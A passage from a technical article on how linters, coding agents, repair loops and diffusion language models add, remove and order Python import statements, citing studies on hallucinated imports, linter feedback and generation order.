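    if isinstance(node, (ast.Import, ast.ImportFrom)):
        for item in node.names:
            imported.add(item.asname or item.name.split(".")[0])
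    elif isinstance(node, ast.Name):
        used.add(node.id)
print(imported - used)
```

The program parses the file, collects the names that the imports define and the names that the code uses, and subtracts the second set from the first. The imports define `csv`, `time`, `requests` and `BeautifulSoup`. The code uses all of them except `time`, so the program prints `{'time'}`, and a tool can delete line 2.

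This version misses some unused imports. If a function had a parameter called `time`, the program would count each use of the parameter as a use of the module. Real linters avoid this by working out which definition each name refers to. They also have to settle some questions by convention. In Python, `import a.b` also loads `a`, which arguably makes a separate `import a` redundant. The Ruff linter's documentation, Astral's *unused-import (F401)*, explains that the rule follows programmers' intuition here rather than Python's behavior.

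### When deleting an unused import breaks something

Some imports matter even though the file never uses the names they define. On Linux and macOS, adding `import readline` to the link script lets the user edit the page address with the arrow keys, because loading that module changes how Python's `input` function works. The script never mentions `readline` again, so the program above would report it as unused. Astral classifies removing unused imports as safe in ordinary files and lists no exception for side effects like this one. A programmer can protect the line by adding the comment `# noqa: F401`, which makes Ruff ignore the unused import.

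Other languages have a way to mark such imports. In Go, an underscore before the package name means the file imports the package only for its side effects. The JavaScript and TypeScript linter Biome makes an exception for an empty import that only adds type information to another library.

A file may also import a name so that other files can get it from there. Suppose a project has a folder called `linktools`, whose `__init__.py` file contains this line:

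```python
from .reader import read_links
```

Other files can now write `from linktools import read_links`, and deleting the line would break them. Ruff therefore treats `__init__.py` files differently. If the import comes from the project itself, Ruff suggests marking it as intentional, either by repeating the name (`import read_links as read_links`) or by adding it to `__all__`, the module's list of public names. For standard-library and third-party imports, it suggests deletion but labels the fix unsafe. These fixes are still in preview. Ruff doesn't make this exception for ordinary files, although other files can import names from them too.

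The third case is an optional import. The following lines choose the faster lxml parser if the machine has it:

```python
try:
    import lxml
    parser = "lxml"
except ImportError:
    parser = "html.parser"
```

Nothing refers to `lxml` as a name, but without the import the code would always choose lxml, and the script would fail on machines that lack it. Astral recommends `importlib.util.find_spec("lxml")`, which checks whether the module is available without importing it.

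Unlike Ruff, Biome labels the removal of any unused import unsafe. According to its message, the import may be left over from an incomplete refactoring, in which case the file is missing code. Model-written code can be incomplete in the same way. If a user asks for a script that waits between downloads, and the model imports `time` but never calls `time.sleep`, deleting the import removes the only sign that the pause is missing.

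### Adding a missing import

Suppose the link script lacks lines 1 and 5. A tool can restore them in four steps.

1. Find the undefined names. Apart from Python's built-in functions, the code uses `csv` and `BeautifulSoup` without defining them.
2. Search an index of the standard library, the project's own files and the installed packages. `csv` is a module, and `BeautifulSoup` is a class in `bs4`.
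3. Choose among the candidates.
4. Insert the line in the header, or extend an existing import from the same module.

The third step can be hard. At least five modules in Python's standard library define a function called `loads`, including `json`, `pickle` and `tomllib`. The choice is obvious if the code says `json.loads(text)`, but if it contains only `loads(text)`, a tool has to guess the data format from the rest of the program. A wrong guess can be dangerous, because `pickle.loads` can run code hidden in the data.

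Go programmers nearly always write the package name in front of the function, which makes it easier to find the right import. Go's `imports` package has long used this to add and remove import statements automatically. But a call to `rand.Read` could refer to either `math/rand` or `crypto/rand`, and only the second is suitable for generating passwords or keys. The function in Go's tools that inserts the import line is mainly designed to reuse existing imports and avoid name clashes. It does not check whether the chosen package is the right one, or even whether it contains the name.

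Deleting an unused import usually requires only the file, but adding a missing one requires information about what is installed and sometimes about what the author meant. An undefined name could be a misspelled variable rather than a missing import. And if `beautifulsoup4` isn't installed, a tool's index of importable names may have no entry for `BeautifulSoup`.

In the forum post *Give the agent access to VS Code / Cursor functions*, a user of the code editor Cursor complains that its agent often gets import paths wrong, while the editor's own suggestions are more accurate. The user proposes letting the agent choose among the editor's suggestions when there are several.

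### Why an invented module can pass

The following program has no unused imports and no undefined names:

```python
from linkreader import read_links

for link in read_links(input("Page address: ")):
    print(link)
```

Ruff reports nothing, even if no module called `linkreader` exists, because the import defines `read_links`, the loop uses it, and Ruff does not check whether the module is installed. Pylint does check, but it also reports correct imports of packages that aren't installed on the machine.

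Type checkers, which test whether each value supports the operations the code performs on it, can catch more. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Mypy and Pyright, on code that six models wrote for three benchmarks. Both needed descriptions of each library's functions, which the researchers generated automatically. Across models and benchmarks, the static tools found between 14% and 85% of invented library features, a category that includes functions and parameters as well as modules. Invented modules were among the easier ones to find, because a tool only has to check whether the name exists.

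The tools also raised many false alarms. On BigCodeBench, Pyright found 20% of GPT-4's faulty answers, and only 34% of the answers it flagged were faulty. The researchers checked errors by hand and estimated that even an ideal static tool would catch 48.5% to 77%, depending on the model and benchmark. The top of that range is below the best detection rate of 85%, so the two ranges probably don't describe the same set of errors.

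### Giving GPT-4o the linter's findings

In a repair loop, a model writes code, a tool checks it, and the model revises the code based on the findings. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, using GPT-4o on 470 Python tasks. They checked the code with Pylint and with Bandit, which looks for security problems, and inserted a description of each problem at the relevant line. The model received one, two, three, five or all of the problems at once, depending on the version of the experiment, and had up to ten rounds to fix them.

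The loop gave each security problem a weight of 10 to 30 and every other problem a weight of 3. If the current program passed its tests, the loop accepted a revision only if the revision also passed and its total weight was no higher. If both versions failed, the loop kept the one with the lower total.

The loop resolved every unused import that Pylint had reported. The share of programs with any Pylint warning, the category that includes unused imports, fell from 55–59% to 11–22%. The loop worked least well when the model was given only one problem at a time. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by about 10 percentage points, to 47% or 48%, but the model was also given details of failed tests.

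The model resolved all the unused imports, but a linter can delete those without a model. At the end, there were still 746 reports of imports that Pylint couldn't find, more than for any other problem except variable names, and the model's revisions had introduced new ones 104 times. Some of these imports were probably correct, but the test machine lacked the packages. Revising the code can't install a missing package, and a model that tries to get rid of the report might replace a suitable library with a worse one.

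The acceptance rule may also have favored broken files. Pylint largely stops after reporting a syntax error because it can't analyze the rest of the file. So if a program already failed its tests and had five style problems, a revision with a syntax error could lower its total weight from 15 to 3. More than 60% of the programs failed their tests at the start, so this could have happened often. The model introduced syntax errors 189 times, and they were still among the ten most common problems in the final programs.

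### A clean report from a broken program

Newer models clear most linter findings in one attempt but often break the program. *LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,061 working solutions to programming-contest problems in C++, Python and Java and gave models each file with its list of findings.

| Method | Files that still passed their tests | Net reduction in findings, in files that passed |
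|---|---|---|
| Automatic fixers | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.6% | 73.0% |

GPT-5.2 removed 86.8% of the findings in the files it broke, almost the same share as in the files that worked, so the linter's report gave almost no indication of which files were broken. The models had one attempt each and could not run the tests, so a loop like the one above could have rejected the broken versions.

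These figures cover all findings, two thirds of which concern style, and Deng and colleagues do not report unused imports separately. The automatic fixers also scored low partly because the tools were mismatched. In Python, for example, Pylint found the problems and Ruff tried to fix them, and the Java tool only changes formatting. It would be sensible to let Ruff delete the unused imports and ask a model only about the problems that remain.

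Models also tend to obey false alarms. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a security tool that flagged server programs for accepting connections from other machines, even though the programs had to accept them. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. Similarly, a model may well delete `import readline` after a warning about it, whereas a developer who thinks a warning is wrong usually ignores it. The paper recommends filtering out false alarms before they reach the model.

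### Looking up the documentation and trying again

*Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* presents a system that combines a repair loop with documentation. Majdoub and colleagues tested it on the 300 framework tasks and five models described earlier.

1. A model lists the third-party libraries that the task needs.
2. The system searches the web for their documentation and extracts import statements and short examples. The model discards what the task doesn't need.
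3. The model writes the program, with instructions to use the imports it has been given.
4. The system compiles the program without running it, and installs any missing packages.
5. The model compares the program with the documentation and the task, and describes any errors. It then rewrites the faulty parts, and the last two steps repeat until the program passes or reaches a limit.

The system reduced library errors by 38.1% (GPT-5) to 54.6% (Mistral) compared with giving each model only the task. The table totals the paper's counts for all five models.

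| Kind of error | Task only | Full system | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 187 | 132 | 29% |
| Wrong path | 322 | 182 | 43% |
| Deprecated import | 373 | 192 | 49% |
| Hallucinated import | 164 | 76 | 54% |
| Unused import | 171 | 71 | 58% |
| All | 1,217 | 653 | 46% |

Unused imports fell the most and missing ones the least, as one would expect if deleting is easier than adding. Still, the system left 71 unused imports that an ordinary linter would have found in a fraction of a second, because it has no linter step and relies on a model to find them. Compiling doesn't catch missing imports, because Python checks little more than syntax at that stage. Without line 1, the link script compiles but fails at line 10 when run.

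The system also raised what *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* calls correctness, from 81% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 77% for Llama 3. The paper counts a program as correct if it compiles and meets the library requirements. The correctness figure seems to be just the share of files without library errors. With DeepSeek-V3, for example, 51 of the 300 files had such errors, and the other 249 are exactly the reported 83%. The paper does not test whether programs do what the task asked, so the higher figures don't show that more of them worked.

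Much of the improvement came from the documentation, which the model received before it wrote any code. Majdoub and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3:

| Version | Library errors |
|---|---|
| Task only | 196 |
| Without documentation | 177 |
| Without the initial list of libraries | 164 |
| Without the model's check of the program | 149 |
| Without compiling and installing | 132 |
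| Full system | 114 |

Repair without documentation achieved little, since rereading the code can't supply the current import path of a LangChain class if the model hasn't learned it. The study didn't test running only a linter and an import fixer on the first draft, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement requires a model.

The loop was short. The paper reports medians of 1.68 to 2.53 rounds, but these are probably means, because the median of 300 whole numbers can't be 1.68.

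### Installing whatever is missing

The fourth step deserves more caution than the paper gives it. When a program imports a package that the machine lacks, the system checks that the package is on PyPI, uses pip to install it without human approval, and imports it to confirm that it works.

The PyPI lookup can't stop slopsquatting. Once an attacker has registered an invented name, the lookup finds it and the system runs the attacker's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) acknowledges the same gap in a detector based on this kind of lookup. The detector also can't detect a genuine package with a compromised dependency.

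If the system always looks up the imported name, it could install an unrelated package that shares the module's name. The import would then succeed, and the system would treat the dependency as resolved.

Automatic installation accounts for only part of the 18-error difference between the last two rows of the table, because the researchers switched it off together with compiling. A more cautious system could ask a person about any package that isn't on an approved list, and run the code in an isolated environment that contains no passwords or access keys.

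### When a formatter deletes an import too early

Many coding agents can run a command, called a hook, automatically after each edit. In Sahu's tutorial *How to Automate Your Workflow With Claude Code Hooks*, the hook runs `ruff check --fix` on the edited file, which deletes unused imports. In the tutorial's example, the agent changes one word in a greeting, and the hook removes two unused imports that were already in the file.

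This can go wrong when an agent makes a change in several steps. Suppose an agent is adding spreadsheet output to an early version of the link script that prints the links. It first adds `import csv` at the top. The hook runs, finds that nothing uses `csv` yet, and deletes the line. The agent then adds the code that calls `csv.writer`, and the script fails because the import is gone.

A bug report for a June 2025 version of Cursor, *Cleanup unused imports creates infinite loop*, describes how the agent kept adding an import and the editor kept deleting it on save. The user suggested that the agent add the import and the code that uses it together, wait to save until both are there, or temporarily turn off the deletion.

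People have the same problem when they write the import first. In *x/tools/gopls* (findleyr, 2022), a member of the Go project describes the frustration of typing an import, saving the file and seeing the line disappear, and mentions similar complaints in user surveys. A Go programmer reported the same behavior in *VSCode keeps deleting my import line* (2025), and a reply recommends turning off cleanup on save and running it by hand. These editor features suit people who write the code first and let the editor add the import.

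An agent can also avoid the deletion by writing the code before the import, but some agents have a check that blocks this order. SWE-agent, a system that fixes reported bugs, reverses any edit that leaves a syntax error or an undefined name. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve model-written code, reports that this check raised the share of problems solved on one benchmark from 15% to 18%. If a project combined such a check with a hook that deletes unused imports, the agent would have to add the import and the code in one edit. Otherwise, the hook would delete the import because nothing uses it yet, or the check would reverse the code because `csv` is undefined.

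The simplest remedy is to leave unused imports alone until the agent has finished. Ultracite is a tool that sets up linters for several coding agents. Its *Agent Hooks* documentation states that its hook doesn't remove unused imports, in case the agent has yet to use them, but still applies other safe fixes after each edit. Adding `--unfixable F401` to the Ruff command in the tutorial's hook would have the same effect.

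The cleanup of unused imports can run later, when the agent finishes responding. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code describes hooks that run once at that point, and the makers of the type checker Pyrefly recommend the same timing for their own check. But an agent may stop halfway through a task to ask a question, after adding an import but before writing the code that needs it. Running the cleanup just before a commit avoids most of these cases.

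## What changes when the imports need not be written first?

Models are good at adding imports to code that someone has already written. In a 2024 test, a system that did this with help from a compiler got 95% of incomplete snippets to compile. But the code doesn't show which modules exist, and a model trained to fill gaps still failed to reproduce about a third of missing import lines exactly. Models that learn to build a file through a series of edits still write each import before the code that uses it. Diffusion models could write the body first, but the ones researchers have measured work roughly from top to bottom.

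### Adding the imports last

An ordinary model can write the imports last if a program requests the body first, requests the imports separately, and then pastes them in at the top. The model still generates text front to back, but the body is now in its context when it writes the imports. For the link script, the context would include `csv.writer` before the model had to write `import csv`. This leaves a real model less to guess, though a perfect predictor would gain nothing from it.

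In JavaScript, even the pasting is unnecessary, because the engine processes imports before it runs the other code. Python also accepts a late import if the code that needs it is inside a function that runs afterward:

```python
def save_links(links):
    with open("links.csv", "w", newline="") as f:
        csv.writer(f).writerows(links)

import csv
save_links([["Home", "/home"]])
```

This program works, although a linter would object to the position of the import.

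Kabir, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ZS4C*, tested a system that adds missing imports to snippets from Stack Overflow. It has two stages.

1. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 reads the snippet and lists the imports it needs. The system repeats the request several times and keeps the most frequent list, because the answers varied even at a temperature of 0. For one Java class, the model once replied that the code needed no imports and twice named the same two.
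2. A compiler or similar tool checks the result. The model receives the error messages, corrects the code and tries again.

The Java prompt includes an instruction to ignore any imports already in the snippet, since they could be wrong. The test snippets contained no imports, so the experiment doesn't show how well this instruction works.

On 267 Java snippets, the system got 95.1% to compile, compared with 63% for SnR, an older tool that works out imports from a database of Java libraries. Its average F1 score for the imports was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of suggested imports that are correct with the share of correct imports that the system finds. With GPT-3.5, 72% of snippets compiled after the first stage and 87.3% after the second, which uses the compiler. Some of the remaining failures came from invented class locations, and others from unwanted changes to the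 code.

People wrote these snippets, mostly using real classes, so a correct set of imports usually existed. Model-written code may call functions that no library has. In the test-writing experiments described earlier, working out the imports from the finished body removed most import errors but added few correct tests. Kabir and colleagues also didn't test having the model write the imports first, so their results don't measure the effect of the order.

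### Filling a gap at the top of the file

Fill-in-the-middle lets a model use the text on both sides of a gap, although it still generates tokens front to back. The method depends on rearranging the training files. A program cuts each file into three parts and puts the middle part last, with a special marker in front of each:

1. the text before the gap
2. the text after the gap
3. the missing text

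If the gap is line 1 of the link script, the first part is empty, the second runs from `import time` to the end of the file, and the third is `import csv`. The model learns to write text after the last marker that fits between the first two parts. When it fills a gap in the header, its input therefore includes the whole body, unless the file is new and being typed from the top, in which case there is no body yet.

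In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues trained small models of this kind to invent fewer names. They collected about 400,000 gaps from public code and had three OpenAI models write plausible wrong answers for them. They then trained two Qwen models on about 100,000 gaps with the correct answers. They used the wrong answers mainly to measure how hard each gap was and to test other training methods.

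The original gaps were at calls to library functions in the body of the file. In an early version of the training data, the model had to write the missing import at the same place, after the code had used the module. The researchers found that the surrounding text revealed the answer, so they moved the gap to the line where the original import had been. The code below the gap still contains clues such as `csv.writer`, but a programmer who adds an import late has the same clues.

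The table shows how often the models reproduced the missing import exactly on the *Delulu* benchmark. Before training, they often wrote the right line and then kept writing, which counts as an error. The last two columns show the results after the researchers cut each answer to the correct number of lines.

| Model | Before training | After training | Before, cut to length | After, cut to length |
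|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 40.7% | 62.5% | 52.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 39.4% | 65.6% | 48.8% | 65.6% |

About half of the smaller model's improvement, and just over a third of the larger one's, came from learning when to stop. The larger model still missed about a third of the imports even when given the body. Some of those answers may have been valid, because an import that lists the right names in a different order also counts as wrong.

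The study also gives direct evidence that the body doesn't show whether a module exists. The researchers showed three small OpenAI models the wrong answers, with the code on both sides of the gap, and asked whether each answer was correct. All three accepted 83.5% of the invented imports, compared with about half of the invented methods, parameters and variables.

After training on import gaps alone, the larger model reproduced only 0.8% of missing passages that were several lines long, down from 16.1% before training. Training on all kinds of gaps instead raised the figure to 22.9%. The model trained only on import gaps had learned to write something short that looked like an import, even when the gap required something else.

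### Learning to write a file as a series of edits

A model can also learn to build a file through a series of edits, as people do. Few recordings of people's edits exist, so Piterbarg and colleagues made artificial ones by taking finished programs apart. Their method, LintSeq, has five steps.

1. Delete a random line from the program.
2. Run a linter on what is left.
3. If the deletion caused new errors, delete the affected lines too, and check again until there are none.
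4. Repeat the first three steps until the file is empty.
5. Reverse the sequence, and record the difference between each version and the next as an edit.

Suppose the first line randomly chosen for deletion from the link script is `import csv`. The linter then reports that `csv` is undefined on line 10, so that line must be deleted too. Deleting it leaves `writer` undefined on line 12, which must also be deleted. The loop on line 11 is now empty, which is a syntax error, and deleting the loop leaves the `with` block on line 9 empty, so that is deleted as well. Deleting one import has removed all four lines that save the links.

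Suppose the next choices are the line that creates `soup`, then `import requests`, which takes the download line with it, and then the two remaining imports. In reverse, the model learns to write the file like this:

| Edit | Lines added |
|---|---|
| 1 | `import time` |
| 2 | `from bs4 import BeautifulSoup` |
| 3 | `import requests` and the line that downloads the page |
| 4 | The line that creates `soup` |
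| 5 | `import csv` and the four lines that save the links |

`BeautifulSoup` is imported two edits before the code that uses it, while `requests` and `csv` are imported in the same edit as the code that uses them. An import can come early because the method seems to act only on errors, and Pylint, the linter the researchers used, classes an unused import as a warning. If unused imports counted as errors, each import would appear in the same edit as the first code that uses it.

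In both cases, no import can come after the code that needs it. A version with `csv.writer` but no `import csv` would contain an undefined name, so the method would have deleted more lines. Even within the fifth edit, the added lines appear from top to bottom, so the model writes `import csv` before `csv.writer`. LintSeq therefore doesn't teach the model to write the call before the import, as the script's author did with `BeautifulSoup`.

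The model has more of the program in its context when it writes some of the imports. In the example, it writes `import csv` after the code that downloads and parses the page. But LintSeq's edits only add lines, so they don't train the model to remove a leftover import such as `import time`.

Piterbarg and colleagues trained six models with 150 million to 14 billion parameters on about 88,900 short Python programs, presented either whole or as edits. Training on edits raised the two smallest models' first-attempt scores on HumanEval from 9.1% to 12.8% and from 11.3% to 13.4%. The four larger models gained an average of 2.3 percentage points on HumanEval and 1.1 on BigCodeBench.

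The improvement was greater when a model had many attempts. With settings that produce varied answers, Llama 3.1 8B solved about 38% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt after either kind of training. Within 50 attempts, it solved 82.7% after training on edits and 64.2% after training on whole programs. Training on edits seems to have made the attempts more varied.

The researchers repeated the experiment without the linter, deleting random lines and ignoring any errors this caused. HumanEval scores for the two smallest models fell from 6.4% to 4.5% and from 8.4% to 6.0%. Random deletion lets an import appear after the code that uses it, but it also splits loops and functions in arbitrary places, so the lower scores are not evidence against late imports. Although LintSeq uses a linter, models trained with it wrote HumanEval programs with linter errors more often than models trained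 on whole programs did. The paper doesn't report import errors separately.

### Returning to the header

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* that an ordinary model can revise earlier code only in an additional pass. A coding agent can make that pass after writing the file, when the body already shows which modules the code uses.

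The agent also needs a reason to go back to the imports. A forgotten `import csv` makes the script fail, but a leftover `import time` does not, so an agent that reacts only to errors will never remove it. A linter or a final reading of the file would catch it.

When an agent adds a feature to an existing file, the imports and the new code are usually far apart, so they often require separate edits, and the agent can make either one first. Writing the code first would let the agent choose the import with the code in view, and would also keep a formatter from deleting the import before the code that uses it is written.

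Agents' logs record the order of their edits. Researchers could count how often an agent changes the imports after writing the code below them, and how many of those changes followed an error message. This would distinguish agents that routinely revise their imports from those that do so only after a failure.

### Importing inside a function

Python also lets a model put an import inside the function that needs it. In the earlier link script, `import csv` could be the first line of `save_links`. The import would still come before the code that uses it, but the model would already have written the function's name and parameter, and the call to `csv.writer` would be two lines away instead of nine. The shorter distance could help, since in the planning experiments described earlier, models rarely prepared for words more than a few tokens ahead.

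*Dream-Coder 7B* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows the model's solution to a programming-contest problem. The program has no imports at the top. It defines two functions, then a third called `main`, which begins with `import sys`, directly above the line that uses `sys` to read the input. The model may have copied this pattern from its training data, and one program doesn't show how common it is.

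Importing a module inside a function has two disadvantages. A wrong import goes unnoticed until something calls the function, and a second function that uses `csv` would need its own import, which the model could omit.

### How diffusion models could write the body first

Dream-Coder is a diffusion language model. Most such models start with a fixed number of masked positions. At each step, the model predicts a token for every masked position, keeps some of the predictions, usually the most probable ones, and masks the rest again. Because it can use tokens both before and after a position to predict what goes there, it could write `csv.writer` first and fill in `import csv` later.

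Many systems limit this freedom by dividing the text into blocks and finishing each block before starting the next. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows the effect on one math problem, using the diffusion model LLaDA. With blocks of 32 tokens, the model filled positions neatly from left to right. Without blocks, the order was still broadly left to right, but the model filled many positions in the second half late. The link script's four imports would probably fit in one 32-token block, so they would be final before the model started most of the body.

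Google's DiffusionGemma has a similar limit on longer files. It fills a canvas of 256 tokens at a time, and once a canvas is finished, the model treats it as fixed text and starts another. The link script would fit on one canvas, but in a file of several hundred lines, the header would be final before most of the code was written, as in ordinary generation.

### Why the order stays close to left to right

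Kim and colleagues tested whether diffusion models use their freedom to fill in a canvas in any order. They had several 7-billion-parameter models, including Dream-Coder, solve Python problems by filling in the most confident positions first. They then had the same models solve each problem 32 times from left to right. They compared each program from the confidence-based method with the left-to-right program whose structure was most similar.

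Programs written in confidence-based order were much closer in structure to the left-to-right programs than those written in random order were. This comparison covers only the finished code, and a model could write the same program in a different order. Xie and colleagues, for example, show Dream-Coder writing a program's outline before its details. But if choosing the order freely led to new solutions, the finished programs should have differed more.

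The researchers' explanation is that a model may predict that a token belongs somewhere in the program without being sure where. They measure this with two quantities. If pᵢ(v) is the probability of token v at masked position i, then:

m(v) = Σ pᵢ(v), summed over all masked positions

LOC(v) = the largest pᵢ(v), divided by m(v)

A high m(v) means that the model predicts the token will appear, and a low LOC(v) means that the probability is spread over several positions. Suppose a model predicts that `csv` will be on the first, second or third line of a header, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Leaving aside uses of `csv` in the body, m is 0.9 and LOC is 0.4 / 0.9, or 0.44. If an opening bracket after `print` has a probability of 0.95 at a single position, the model fills in the bracket first, even though the total probability for `csv` is almost as high.

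Kim and colleagues found that many tokens with a high total probability remained masked because the probability was spread across positions, while the tokens that the models filled in had a clear position. A model trained by reinforcement learning to choose the order itself also produced programs close to the left-to-right ones.

The paper doesn't examine imports, and its example is a `return` statement that could go in several places. A model that need not write imports first might write them later, or it might still write them early. The exact line for `csv` may be uncertain, but the header's position is more predictable than that of almost anything else in a file. The word `import` at the very top may be one of the easiest tokens to fill in early, which would commit the model to an import before it has chosen a module.

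A fixed canvas also makes it hard to add a missing import. If a model has filled in the top of the file and then writes a call to `csv.writer`, it has no free line for `import csv`, and inserting one would move everything below it.

One of the researchers' two remedies, FlexMDM, can insert new masked positions between existing tokens. In principle, it could add a line at the top of the file when the body turns out to need another module. The researchers built it by training Dream-Coder further on about 2.6 million Python examples. It moved back and forth between parts of a program much more than Dream-Coder did.

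The benefits for the finished code were mixed. FlexMDM solved more HumanEval problems than Dream-Coder within 16 attempts, but fewer within four (78.7% compared with 81.3%). The two performed about equally overall on MBPP, another benchmark.

### What DiffusionGemma writes first

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) describe a model that sometimes writes later code first. When they asked DiffusionGemma for a Python function that processes a list of numbers, it began with the function's name and outline, then wrote the main loop, and then filled in the variables and comments that come earlier in the function. They report the same pattern for many other coding prompts, but don't count how often it occurred.

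DiffusionGemma can also revise an earlier token after writing later ones. When asked to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning, it first predicted 9, then changed the answer to 8 after writing the reasoning. It could correct an import in the same way. But Engels and colleagues also saw early answers become fixed, often because changing them would have shifted the text that followed. `import json` would probably fit in the space taken by `import csv`, but adding a forgotten import would shift the rest of the file.

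Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, measured the order in which the same model accepted tokens in 600 outputs. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model accepts tokens strictly from left to right and 0 if position makes no difference. The average was 0.43 for HumanEval, 0.60 for MBPP and about zero for short pieces of JSON.

The order looked more regular on a larger scale. For math problems, tau rose from 0.59 when the researchers grouped tokens in fours to 0.91 with groups of 64, and other tasks showed a similar rise. This suggests that the model usually starts on the top of a file before the bottom, with a lot of variation in between, which is compatible with the examples Engels and colleagues describe. But the measure treats a group as started once its first token is accepted, so a header would count as early even if the model had accepted the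 word `import` and left the module name open until later.

The model also accepts about 23 tokens per step on HumanEval, so a short header and the first call that uses it could become final in the same step.

Neither study of DiffusionGemma looks at imports, and HumanEval is a poor test for them because it supplies some of the imports itself. A better test would have the model write complete programs that need several libraries, and record when each module name and the first call to that module become final. Researchers could then see whether imports finalized before the call or after it were more often wrong or unused.
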